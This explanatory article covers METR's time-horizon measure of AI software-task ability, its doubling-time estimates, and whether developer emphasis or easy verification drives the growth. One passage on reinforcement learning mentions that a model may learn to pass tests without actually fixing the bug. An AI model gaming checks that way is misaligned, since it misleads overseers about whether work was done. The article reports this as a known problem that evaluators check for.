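# Does developers' focus on coding explain why AI software time horizons grow so fast?

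## How the length of software tasks AI can do is measured, and how fast it has grown

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the system completes at a given success rate, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 to put very weak and very strong models on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) applied it to frontier models, meaning models at or near the best measured capability at their release. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The doubling time, which is how long the frontier time horizon takes to double, was about seven months over that period. It is three to four months in estimates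 that start in 2023 or 2024.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an AI system works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker with results for each model, notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split them up.

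### From timed humans to a curve

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Kwa and colleagues had more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates instead for 21 tasks.

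Then the AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. METR runs each agent several times on each task (about eight in the 2025 paper, six in its current procedure) and scores the runs automatically. If a task yields a graded score, METR converts it to a pass or a fail using a threshold set at human performance.

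The third step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the passes and fails:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The fit estimates two numbers for each agent, the time horizon h and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the task length at which the fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

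Suppose a hypothetical agent has h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86 (using natural logarithms). On a 30-minute task, log 120 − log 30 is 1.39. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.19, so the predicted chance of success is σ(1.19), or 77%. On an eight-hour task, the same calculation gives −1.19, or 23%. The predicted chance is 80% at 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Real models have about the same ratio, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days.

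A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to the next. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To get the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If every human time in the suite were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor as well, but the slope of the line, and so the estimated doubling time, would not change.

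### What the tasks are

The original suite held 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR calibrated against human completion times, supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. The remaining 66 were fragments of a software developer's work that take 30 seconds or less. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023.

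The suite is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with a little general research and reasoning. Short tasks include picking out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, which takes one minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes a person nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, with the rules to be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a trading simulator run about 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

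The measure leaves out most work outside software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different absolute levels. Even within software, the tasks are cleaner than those in a real job, because each is self-contained and has a clear criterion that a program can check. Real tasks rarely come with automatic scoring, and they often involve other people, limited resources, changing conditions and a demand for high reliability. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks of a given length, though performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's measurements for the best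 models had passed 16 hours months earlier.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes contractors who are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a newcomer two hours. When METR tried this method on changes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained that code, and the AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times.

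### Three months, four months or seven

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows the resulting doubling times beside those from the original suite, with 95% confidence intervals where METR stated them. The last column shows the newer figures as yearly growth.

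| Models released | Original suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The estimates differ mostly because they start in different years. Growth was slower before 2023, so a line fitted to the whole series averages the slow years with the fast ones. The estimate that starts in 2024 shows the fastest growth but uses the fewest models. Kwa and colleagues had already expressed low confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because they had only seven frontier models to fit.

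The mix of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. With the new suite, METR's time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts this change in exchange for a better suite.

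Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The refit showed that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so any growth rate measured from that point includes some of these easier doublings.

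That probably does not explain most of the speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite, already past the flat stretch. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days. Two points with wide error bars are weak evidence of a trend, but they do not look like a return to a seven-month doubling time.

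Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) refitted METR's series in October 2026 for *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether firms will write their own software instead of buying it. By then the series included models released up to April 2026, and METR had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Their doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with an interval of 102 to 154. This agrees with METR's 131 days, as expected from mostly the same data, and is longer than the 89-day figure mainly because the window starts a year earlier. Press accounts sometimes attribute the four-month figure to the wrong chart. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes it to METR's original plot, which showed seven months.

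Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans also has little effect on the estimated growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for the failed human attempts that METR discards and for the uncertainty in tasks that only a few people tried. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

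An error that grows or shrinks with task length could still distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues seem to have found one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suspected that annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks in particular take, which would make older models look weaker than they were and growth since then look faster. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR's data may have a similar bias, because stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, but could not test for it.

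### The ceiling at 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and it is running out of longer ones. Of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR timed humans on only five and estimated the rest. With so few long tasks, one or two results can greatly change the highest time horizon estimates. This effect was already visible for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated time horizon of 320 minutes had an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

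By February 2026 the suite was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Malo and colleagues report that the highest estimate in the series is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. They excluded models above 16 hours from their fit, as METR does, and describe the series as no longer actively updated. A flat or missing line after that date would reflect the suite's limits, so it would not be evidence that progress had slowed.

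On 20 November 2026 METR published a successor, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The rest of the title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes far longer tasks than before, some of them open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models lag on work that calls for judgment, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. That account gives no new doubling time, and the figures above all come from the older tasks.

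### Practice with an automatic score

Models get better at such tasks partly through reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. The model practises repeatedly in RL environments, which are task settings with a starting state, tools and an automatic score. The score comes from a verifier, which may be a test suite, an answer key, a proof checker, a human grader or another model.

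Suppose a small program for handling dates crashes on 29 February. An engineer builds an environment from a copy of the broken code, a command line and a one-sentence instruction to fix the bug. The verifier is a set of tests. One checks that the program returns a valid date for 29 February 2024, and the others check that everything that used to work still does. The model makes 50 attempts, each on a fresh copy, and four pass. Those four score 1 and the rest 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make steps like those in the four successful attempts more likely. The tests run in seconds without anyone having to read the code, and the engineer can do the same with thousands of other bugs. A model may also learn to pass the tests without fixing anything, so METR checks its own runs for this before it publishes a horizon.

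METR's tasks are built much the same way, with a starting state, tools and automatic scoring. METR uses the scores to measure what models can do, but developers can use similar scores to train them. According to Newsroom America's summary, reinforcement learning has led to gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It works less well for tasks like choosing a new research direction, where nobody can say exactly what counts as success or find out quickly whether the choice was right.

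The length of software tasks AI can do has doubled about every four months since 2023. This may be because AI developers chose to put so much effort into coding, or because code is so easy to check that AI would have improved quickly at it whatever they chose.

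## Two explanations and what each predicts

Software horizons can be longer than those in other fields at a given date, which is a difference in level, or they can be lengthening faster, which is a difference in growth rate. Heavy spending on coding could raise the level once without changing the growth rate. A four-month doubling time that has lasted for years must have an ongoing cause.

### Developers concentrate on coding

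The emphasis explanation is that software horizons grow fast because developers put unusually high effort into coding through reinforcement learning (RL), data and products. RL effort is the computing power, money and engineering time that go into having models practice coding tasks. Data effort is collecting or buying material for models to learn from, such as public code, old bug reports with their fixes, and solutions from paid programmers. Product effort goes into coding tools like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which bring in revenue and show developers where their models fail. Product effort probably affects measured horizons mostly by influencing what developers train their next models to do.

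The timing roughly fits, since METR's shortest doubling times come from windows that start in 2023 or 2024, and RL became a major part of training within those windows. In a passage quoted on Willison's blog (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote that RL on automatically checkable tasks, such as math and code puzzles, emerged in 2025 as the new major stage of training. Patel and AJ (2025), in the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, name RL as the reason that models were scoring higher on software engineering benchmarks at lower cost.

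If the speed-up came from a sudden increase in RL, it might also end. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put METR's doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress closer to the historical average. A commenter on the post attributed the four-month doublings to developers picking "the low-hanging RL fruit for coding and SWE" (software engineering) and to rapid growth in the computing power that models use while they work. The commenter expected more of the same to sustain the fast trend but not speed it up again.

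Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours on METR's newer suite, so at that rate the frontier would have reached roughly ten hours by April 2026. The highest estimate for a model from that month is well above that, though beyond the range METR considers reliable, so growth had not slowed as much as he expected.

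Still, RL may need more compute for the same gain as tasks get longer, because a pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on long chains of reasoning, at around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, yielded less than one bit for every 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) generated. Earlier training on shorter tasks had yielded more per token. Another reader of Greenblatt's post argued that a model learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months for a single attempt, which would make a two-month doubling time hard to sustain.

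Others expect performance to jump again once companies have better RL environments. Their argument, described in a follow-up post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is that companies scaled up the computing power for RL but trained models in poor environments because they could not find enough good ones quickly. If that is right, data was holding back coding, and developers' emphasis on coding could produce further gains.

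### Code is easy to check

According to the verification explanation, software horizons grow fast regardless of what developers prefer, because code is unusually easy to check. Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can score an attempt at a task.

Checking a solution often takes much less work than finding it, which the AI researcher Jason Wei calls asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in and almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly see whether the site works, though not whether it has a security hole. Some tasks have little or no asymmetry, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. For other tasks checking is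 harder, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

According to Wei's "verifier's law," the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that anyone who can score solutions to a task can build an RL environment for it.

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy reaches a similar rule by comparing AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether someone could write down the exact procedure, as they could for typing and bookkeeping. For neural networks, he asks whether a model can practise the task, which requires an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable. When a model cannot practise, developers have to hope that skills carry over from other tasks or rely on weaker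 methods such as imitation. He lists code and mathematics among the fast-moving areas, and creative work, strategy and tasks that need context and common sense among the slow ones.

The table applies Wei's five criteria and Karpathy's three conditions to four kinds of task. Wei gives the examples of a test suite, an answer key, a fact-checked essay and a dietary claim. The remaining ratings are judgments based on Wei's and Karpathy's definitions.

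| Condition | Code with a test suite | Maths with an answer key | An essay | A claim that a diet improves health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, in principle |
| Fast: checking takes seconds | Usually | Yes | No | No, it takes years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with AI judges | Barely |
| Low noise: the score closely tracks quality | Depends on the tests | Yes, for the final answer | No | No, because people vary and abandon diets |
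| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | By averaging passes and fails | By averaging passes and fails | Roughly, by readers' preferences | Yes, by the size of the effect |
| Resettable: a new attempt can start afresh | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient: many attempts are affordable | Yes | Yes | To write, but not to grade | No |
| Rewardable: an automatic process scores each attempt | Yes | Yes | Only with AI judges | No |

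The essay and the dietary claim do badly for different reasons. Readers disagree about what makes an essay good, but a panel of AI judges could still score thousands of essays an hour, and a model could train on those scores. The dietary claim has a true answer, but nobody can find it quickly. More computing power would therefore help with the essay but do little for the dietary claim.

AI does well at code and maths partly because the work is easy to check, often because someone prepared answers or tests in advance. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and that a test suite with good coverage does much the same for code. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own checks, such as a coding task supplied with tests, from problems that can be checked only with extra information. Without the answer, checking a competition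 maths problem is almost as hard as solving it. A developer can use the answer key during training and then hope that the model generalises to problems without one.

Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is weaker support than it looks because, as he says, a benchmark that did not meet the first four criteria would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks AI has solved would therefore be mostly easy to verify even if verifiability made no difference to progress. Testing the law also requires knowing how fast AI is improving at things that are hard to verify.

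Wei's law is also about how easily developers can train a model, not directly about how fast time horizons grow. Easy checking might have given coding a head start, with other fields then improving just as quickly. The verification explanation can account for a short doubling time only if easy checking makes each successive increase in effort produce more progress than it otherwise would.

### Karpathy adds what developers care about

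In April 2026 Karpathy revised his account in a talk at a Sequoia Capital conference. He was trying to explain why the same model could restructure a 100,000-line code base and also advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. He stated the revision most directly in a post on X about a week later, where he wrote that verifiability was part of the answer and economics was another part, because "revenue/TAM dictates what the frontier labs choose" to include in RL training (Karpathy, 2026). TAM, or total addressable market, is the most a product could earn if everyone who might want it bought it. He added that he was still not fully satisfied with this account.

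In the talk, Karpathy shortened this to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". According to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he thought developers had probably left out many checkable environments because the resulting skills were not useful enough. He gave code as an example of a skill that developers had favoured for its economic value.

Karpathy also gave chess as an example. OpenAI's models got much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy said that someone at OpenAI had decided to add a large amount of chess data. His account is second-hand, since he had seen this on the internet, but it shows how a developer's focus can improve a model at a task that was just as checkable before.

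*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) gives a longer account with a rough formula, in which a spike in capability is approximately verifiability times training attention times data coverage times economic value. Karpathy says at the top of the post that an AI model wrote that part, and that he read it through without finding glaring mistakes. The formula is best treated as a mnemonic. Three of its four factors overlap, since training attention and data coverage are both forms of developers' emphasis and economic value is a reason for emphasis. Multiplying the factors also implies that a model has no spike at all where any of them is zero, and nobody has measured whether that is true.

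Karpathy kept his original claim. He said verifiability makes a task tractable even if the big developers ignore it, because a smaller company can build its own environments and train a model on them. If he is right, developers' focus determines which checkable tasks improve first, and the neglected ones should improve quickly once anyone works on them.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

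Developers have several reasons to spend their RL budgets on coding. Engineers can build automatic scoring for it, customers pay for it, and it helps developers with their own AI research, which involves a lot of programming. A comment under Greenblatt's post argues that software engineering is probably the biggest bottleneck in automating AI research, so advances in coding could speed up later AI progress.

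The first of these reasons implies that developers emphasize fields where results are easy to verify. But emphasis also makes a field easier to verify, since developers pay for tests, answer keys and human graders in the fields they care about. The same commenter suggested that old bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and partly automated pipelines could supply RL environments at much larger scale. Better models would then help collect and filter more environments, which would help train better models. A field that got an early lead this way could end up with the most money and the best verifiers, and it would be hard to tell later which came first.

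Karpathy's complaints about the quality of AI-written code can be used to support either explanation. In the edited transcript included in his summary of the talk, he describes the code as often bloated, repetitive and brittle, even when it works. He could not get a model to keep simplifying a small program for training language models, however he prompted it. He suspected that RL contained no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one, and said that nothing fundamental prevented improvement because "the labs just haven't done it yet." That last remark can be cited for the emphasis explanation, while supporters of the verification explanation can point out that tests check whether code works and not whether it is elegant.

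Data on spending would be of limited help, because both explanations would fit if coding got the most RL money and also improved fastest. Cases where effort and verifiability don't go together are more informative, such as when developers spend heavily on something hard to check.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two causes could leave different traces. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, and it rests on an assumed formula that nobody has fitted to real spending:

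log2(horizon) = a × log2(effort in the field) + c

Log2 counts doublings, so a is how many times the horizon doubles each time effort doubles. The constant c sets the level. Suppose developers' total effort doubles every six months and each field gets a share of it.

| Scenario | a | Horizon doublings in 18 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field's share stays at 5% | 1 | 3 | 6 months |
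| Field's share stays at 40% | 1 | 3 | 6 months |
| Field's share rises steadily from 10% to 40% | 1 | 5 | 3.6 months |
| Field's share stays at 40%, but attempts are hard to check | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 months |

A field with a 40% share of effort gets eight times as much as a field with a 5% share. With a = 1, its horizon is therefore eight times as long at any given date. Eight times is three doublings, and both horizons double every six months, so the field with the smaller share stays 18 months behind. A constant preference for coding, however strong, can therefore give coding a large lead but doesn't make its horizon grow faster.

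A rising preference does change the growth rate. If the field's share goes from 10% to 40% in 18 months, it doubles twice while total effort doubles three times. The horizon then doubles five times, or once every 3.6 months. Once the share stops rising, the doubling time goes back to six months. A developer that kept raising the share at the same pace would reach 100% in about 12 months. If software horizons kept doubling every four months for much longer than that, a growing share could not be the whole explanation, although total effort might be growing faster than the example assumes.

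Weak verification could lower a, because noisy or expensive scores waste much of the practice. Halving a lengthens the doubling time from six months to 12 for as long as checking stays weak. If the verification explanation is right, fields that are hard to check should show this slower growth. If checkability only raised c, checkable fields would have a fixed lead but grow at the same rate as other fields, exactly as if developers had always given them a larger share of the effort.

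Either effect would be hard to see in the horizon of a single model. A share that rises from 10% to 40% makes the horizon four times as long as a constant 10% share would, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is about that wide. Telling the explanations apart requires trends over many models, preferably in several fields.

### General progress and work that splits easily

Software horizons might also be growing because models are getting better at everything. Developers train larger models with better methods and let them use more computing power on each task, and these improvements are not specific to any field. The simplest version of this explanation predicts similar growth rates everywhere, including in fields that are hard to check and get little attention. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, at very different levels, which is consistent with this prediction. But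 the worked example also gives similar growth rates when every field keeps a constant share, so they would not rule out emphasis as the reason for software's lead.

General progress would also make differences between fields look smaller. Suppose it adds one doubling a year to every horizon in the worked example. The horizon in the field with a = 1 then doubles every four months instead of six, and the horizon in the field with a = 0.5 doubles every six months instead of 12. The second field's horizon now grows two-thirds as fast as the first's, up from half as fast. A modest difference in growth between easily checked and hard-to-check fields might therefore come from a large difference in how well RL works in them.

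Software time horizons may also grow fast because software projects are easy to split up. A programmer can write one part of a program, save it and leave the next part to someone else. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog argued that once AI could reliably do tasks of a certain length, an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to other agents) should be able to split a project of any length into tasks of that length. The reader guessed, without much confidence, that eight hours would be enough for most tasks, and expected horizons on well-specified tasks to rise sharply at some point.

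Commenters on Greenblatt's post disagreed about whether this would work. One described doing long tasks as a series of small ones, each taking less than a day, including the administrative work of deciding what to do next. Another answered that being able to do every part of a task does not mean knowing what the parts are. Someone replied that managers break projects into parts for their staff and that this is itself a fairly short task, so an AI could presumably learn it too.

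If splitting were the main cause, growth should speed up once horizons are long enough. METR's estimates passed eight hours in 2026 without an obvious leap, but its suite has so few longer tasks that it could easily miss one. Splitting also depends partly on checking. An orchestrator that cannot tell whether a part works will build the next part on top of the mistake, and programmers usually find such mistakes by running tests. Splitting and verifiability may therefore cause growth in the same fields.

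### Predictions

The table shows what each main explanation predicts if it is the dominant cause. The emphasis entries assume that RL works about equally well everywhere (the same a) and that coding's share of effort has been rising. The verification entries assume that easy checking raises a.

| Situation | Emphasis explanation | Verification explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable field that gets little effort | Low level, and slower growth than software while coding's share is rising | Low level, but growth about as fast as software |
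| A favoured field that is hard to check | Fast growth while its share of effort rises | Slow growth despite the spending |
| Software tasks that differ in how checkable they are | Similar growth, if developers train on both kinds | Faster growth where a reliable test exists |
| Developers that differ in emphasis | The coding-focused developer leads on software, and its horizon grows faster while its focus increases | Similar growth on software at every developer that trains on it seriously |
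| A shift of effort to new fields | New fields speed up and software slows down | New fields speed up only where attempts are easy to check |

If splitting work into parts drives the growth, time horizons would grow faster in fields whose work is easy to divide, whether or not developers focus on those fields. General progress would produce about the same growth in every field.

The emphasis and verification explanations predict the same level of time horizon in a neglected field, so only the growth rate there can distinguish them. The comparison is fair only if developers put some effort into the field. If they put in none, a model has nothing to practise on, however good the verifier is, and any progress has to carry over from other fields.

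A field that developers focus on but where work is hard to check is a cleaner test, because the two explanations make opposite predictions there. Developers have been creating such cases. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Some of that work is easy to check, such as whether a formula gives the right total, and some is not, such as whether a forecast's assumptions are sensible.

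Comparing developers may understate the effect of focusing on coding, because a developer that neglects coding can still get some of the benefit of a rival's spending on it. Companies hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, and if the same suppliers sell training environments to all of them, they also share some of their data.

In the worked example, if coding's share of effort fell from 40% back to 20% over 18 months, the software horizon would double twice instead of three times, and its doubling time would rise from six months to nine. Software would slow down even with perfect verifiers, because the formula makes growth depend on effort under both explanations. The slowdown alone therefore can't distinguish them, but it would favour the emphasis explanation if the fields that receive the money sped up regardless of how easy their work is to check.

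All of these tests share a practical problem. Measuring a horizon and training a model with RL both require scoring attempts, so the fields where models are hardest to train are also the hardest to measure. One way around this is to pay people to grade. A study might need a few hundred graded attempts, which is affordable, while RL might need millions, which is not. Researchers can then measure progress on work that developers cannot cheaply train on. If they use only automatic scores, they will tend to pick the most checkable part of a hard-to-check field and overestimate how closely the field's growth resembles software's.

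## METR's comparison of nine benchmarks: is software growth unusually fast?

Both explanations assume that software horizons grow faster than horizons in other fields. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time horizon paper, thought so in April 2025, shortly after OpenAI released o3. He wrote in a forum discussion that a four-month doubling time was faster than progress in most other domains. He guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which developers can use for reinforcement learning (RL), while ability on more realistic tasks would follow the older seven-month trend. One reason he gave was the growing gap between what models could do on well-defined tasks and what they could do in METR's own code base.

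Kwa then compared software with five of the other domains in a preliminary study, *Cross-domain time horizon*. METR's full study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, followed in July 2025 and used nine benchmarks. In both, software's growth rate ranked near the middle.

### Turning published scores into time horizons

METR ran almost no new experiments for the study. It chose benchmarks that had public scores for many frontier models and some basis for estimating how long each task takes a person. It then fitted nearly the same curve as in its original work, with one addition for guessing:

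p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

As before, h is the model's horizon, t is the human time for the task and β is the slope. The new term c is the chance of getting the answer right by luck. METR set it to zero for free-response questions and to 1/n for questions with n options. On a four-option question c is 25%, so a model with a one-hour horizon should get 62.5% of one-hour questions right. It knows the answer to half of them and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest.

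Some benchmarks publish results for each task, or for easy, medium and hard groups, so METR could estimate both the horizon (h) and the slope (β). Others publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For those, METR assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score. With that slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

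Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 15, 30 and 60 minutes, and nobody can guess the answers. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon scores 64% overall. A two-hour horizon gives 76%, four hours 85% and eight hours 91%. The longest task takes an hour, so every horizon above that is an extrapolation, and an eight-hour model scores six percentage points higher than a four-hour one.

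The assumed slope also affects the growth rate. If the true slope in this example were 1.2, a score of 91% would mean a horizon of about two hours and 20 minutes instead of eight hours. A model that improved from 76% to 91% would have doubled its horizon once, not twice. Assuming half the true slope therefore makes progress look about twice as fast as it is. METR found an error of this kind when it tested the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The real slope there is much steeper than 0.6, and the shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini a far longer horizon than the full method.

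The human times are rough too. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa used the times he had needed for similar problems while preparing for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for an easy one, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. For MATH, a set of contest problems, he timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions in three hours, he assumed the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

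METR also raised its time estimates for tasks that people often fail, by counting the total time that a series of people would spend before one of them succeeded. Under Kwa's assumptions, the last AIME question takes about 24 minutes, but only one in ten people at the chosen ability level solves it, so its adjusted length is about four hours. The first question stays at about five minutes. The adjustment therefore widens the contest's range of task lengths from about five-fold to about 50-fold, so a model that moves up through the questions appears to gain many more doublings in time horizon.

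The scores also add noise. Leaderboards mix models with different scaffolds, and some leave out the best models of a given period. One set of AIME scores showed faster growth than another, probably because it lacked models from early 2024. METR checked the shortcut on its own suite, where it had full results, and the horizons were always within a factor of two of the original estimates and usually within 25%. This supports the arithmetic but is weaker evidence for the other benchmarks, because METR's suite has carefully timed tasks and a slope that is right by construction.

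### Software in the middle

The table gives each benchmark's frontier horizon in early 2025 and its doubling time. Where METR gives a single range for the coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, the table repeats that range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Frontier horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software, machine learning and research | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
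| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming problems | 30 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real bug reports from open-source projects | 30 to 200+ minutes | About 70 days in Kwa and colleagues' paper |
| MATH | Contest problems, no tools allowed | 30 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Mock AIME | Practice versions of the AIME | 30 to 200+ minutes | About 3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-written science questions with several options | About 110 minutes in the preliminary version | 2 to 6 months |
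| WebArena | Tasks on websites, with the page supplied as text | About 50 times shorter than software | Similar to software |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer, with screenshots | 40 to 100 times shorter than software | Similar to software |
| Tesla's driving software | Driving without the human taking over | Roughly similar to software in the preliminary version | About 20 months |

A four-month doubling time was therefore typical of the benchmarks that test reasoning. Time horizons grew somewhat faster on mathematics contests than on software, and much more slowly on driving. METR found exponential or slightly faster than exponential growth in every domain, and no clear slowdown in any.

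This is some evidence against the view that software grows fast because developers favour coding. Horizons on science questions grew at a similar rate, and no developer earns much from answering GPQA. But developers advertise their GPQA and AIME scores, so they may train for those benchmarks. A commenter on *Cross-domain time horizon* said that hard mathematics was about the easiest long task to train on, since it needs only text and comes with known answers, and that OpenAI had recently put a lot of effort into it. Mathematics is thus a second field that developers favoured and where they could easily check answers.

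Another commenter noticed that domains starting with short horizons had mostly grown faster than those starting with long ones. If that pattern is general, some of the similarity in growth rates comes from weaker domains catching up. A benchmark's growth rate would then depend partly on when developers began working seriously on the skill, and one or two years of data could not show whether the rates would stay similar.

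The best models had also become so good at GPQA that they did little worse on long questions than on short ones. The horizon has no stable value once success stops depending on length. METR dropped video understanding for this reason. Its rule was to exclude a benchmark if the slope of success against length was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that gentle decline continued, the model would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what it can do.

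### Coding benchmarks against one another

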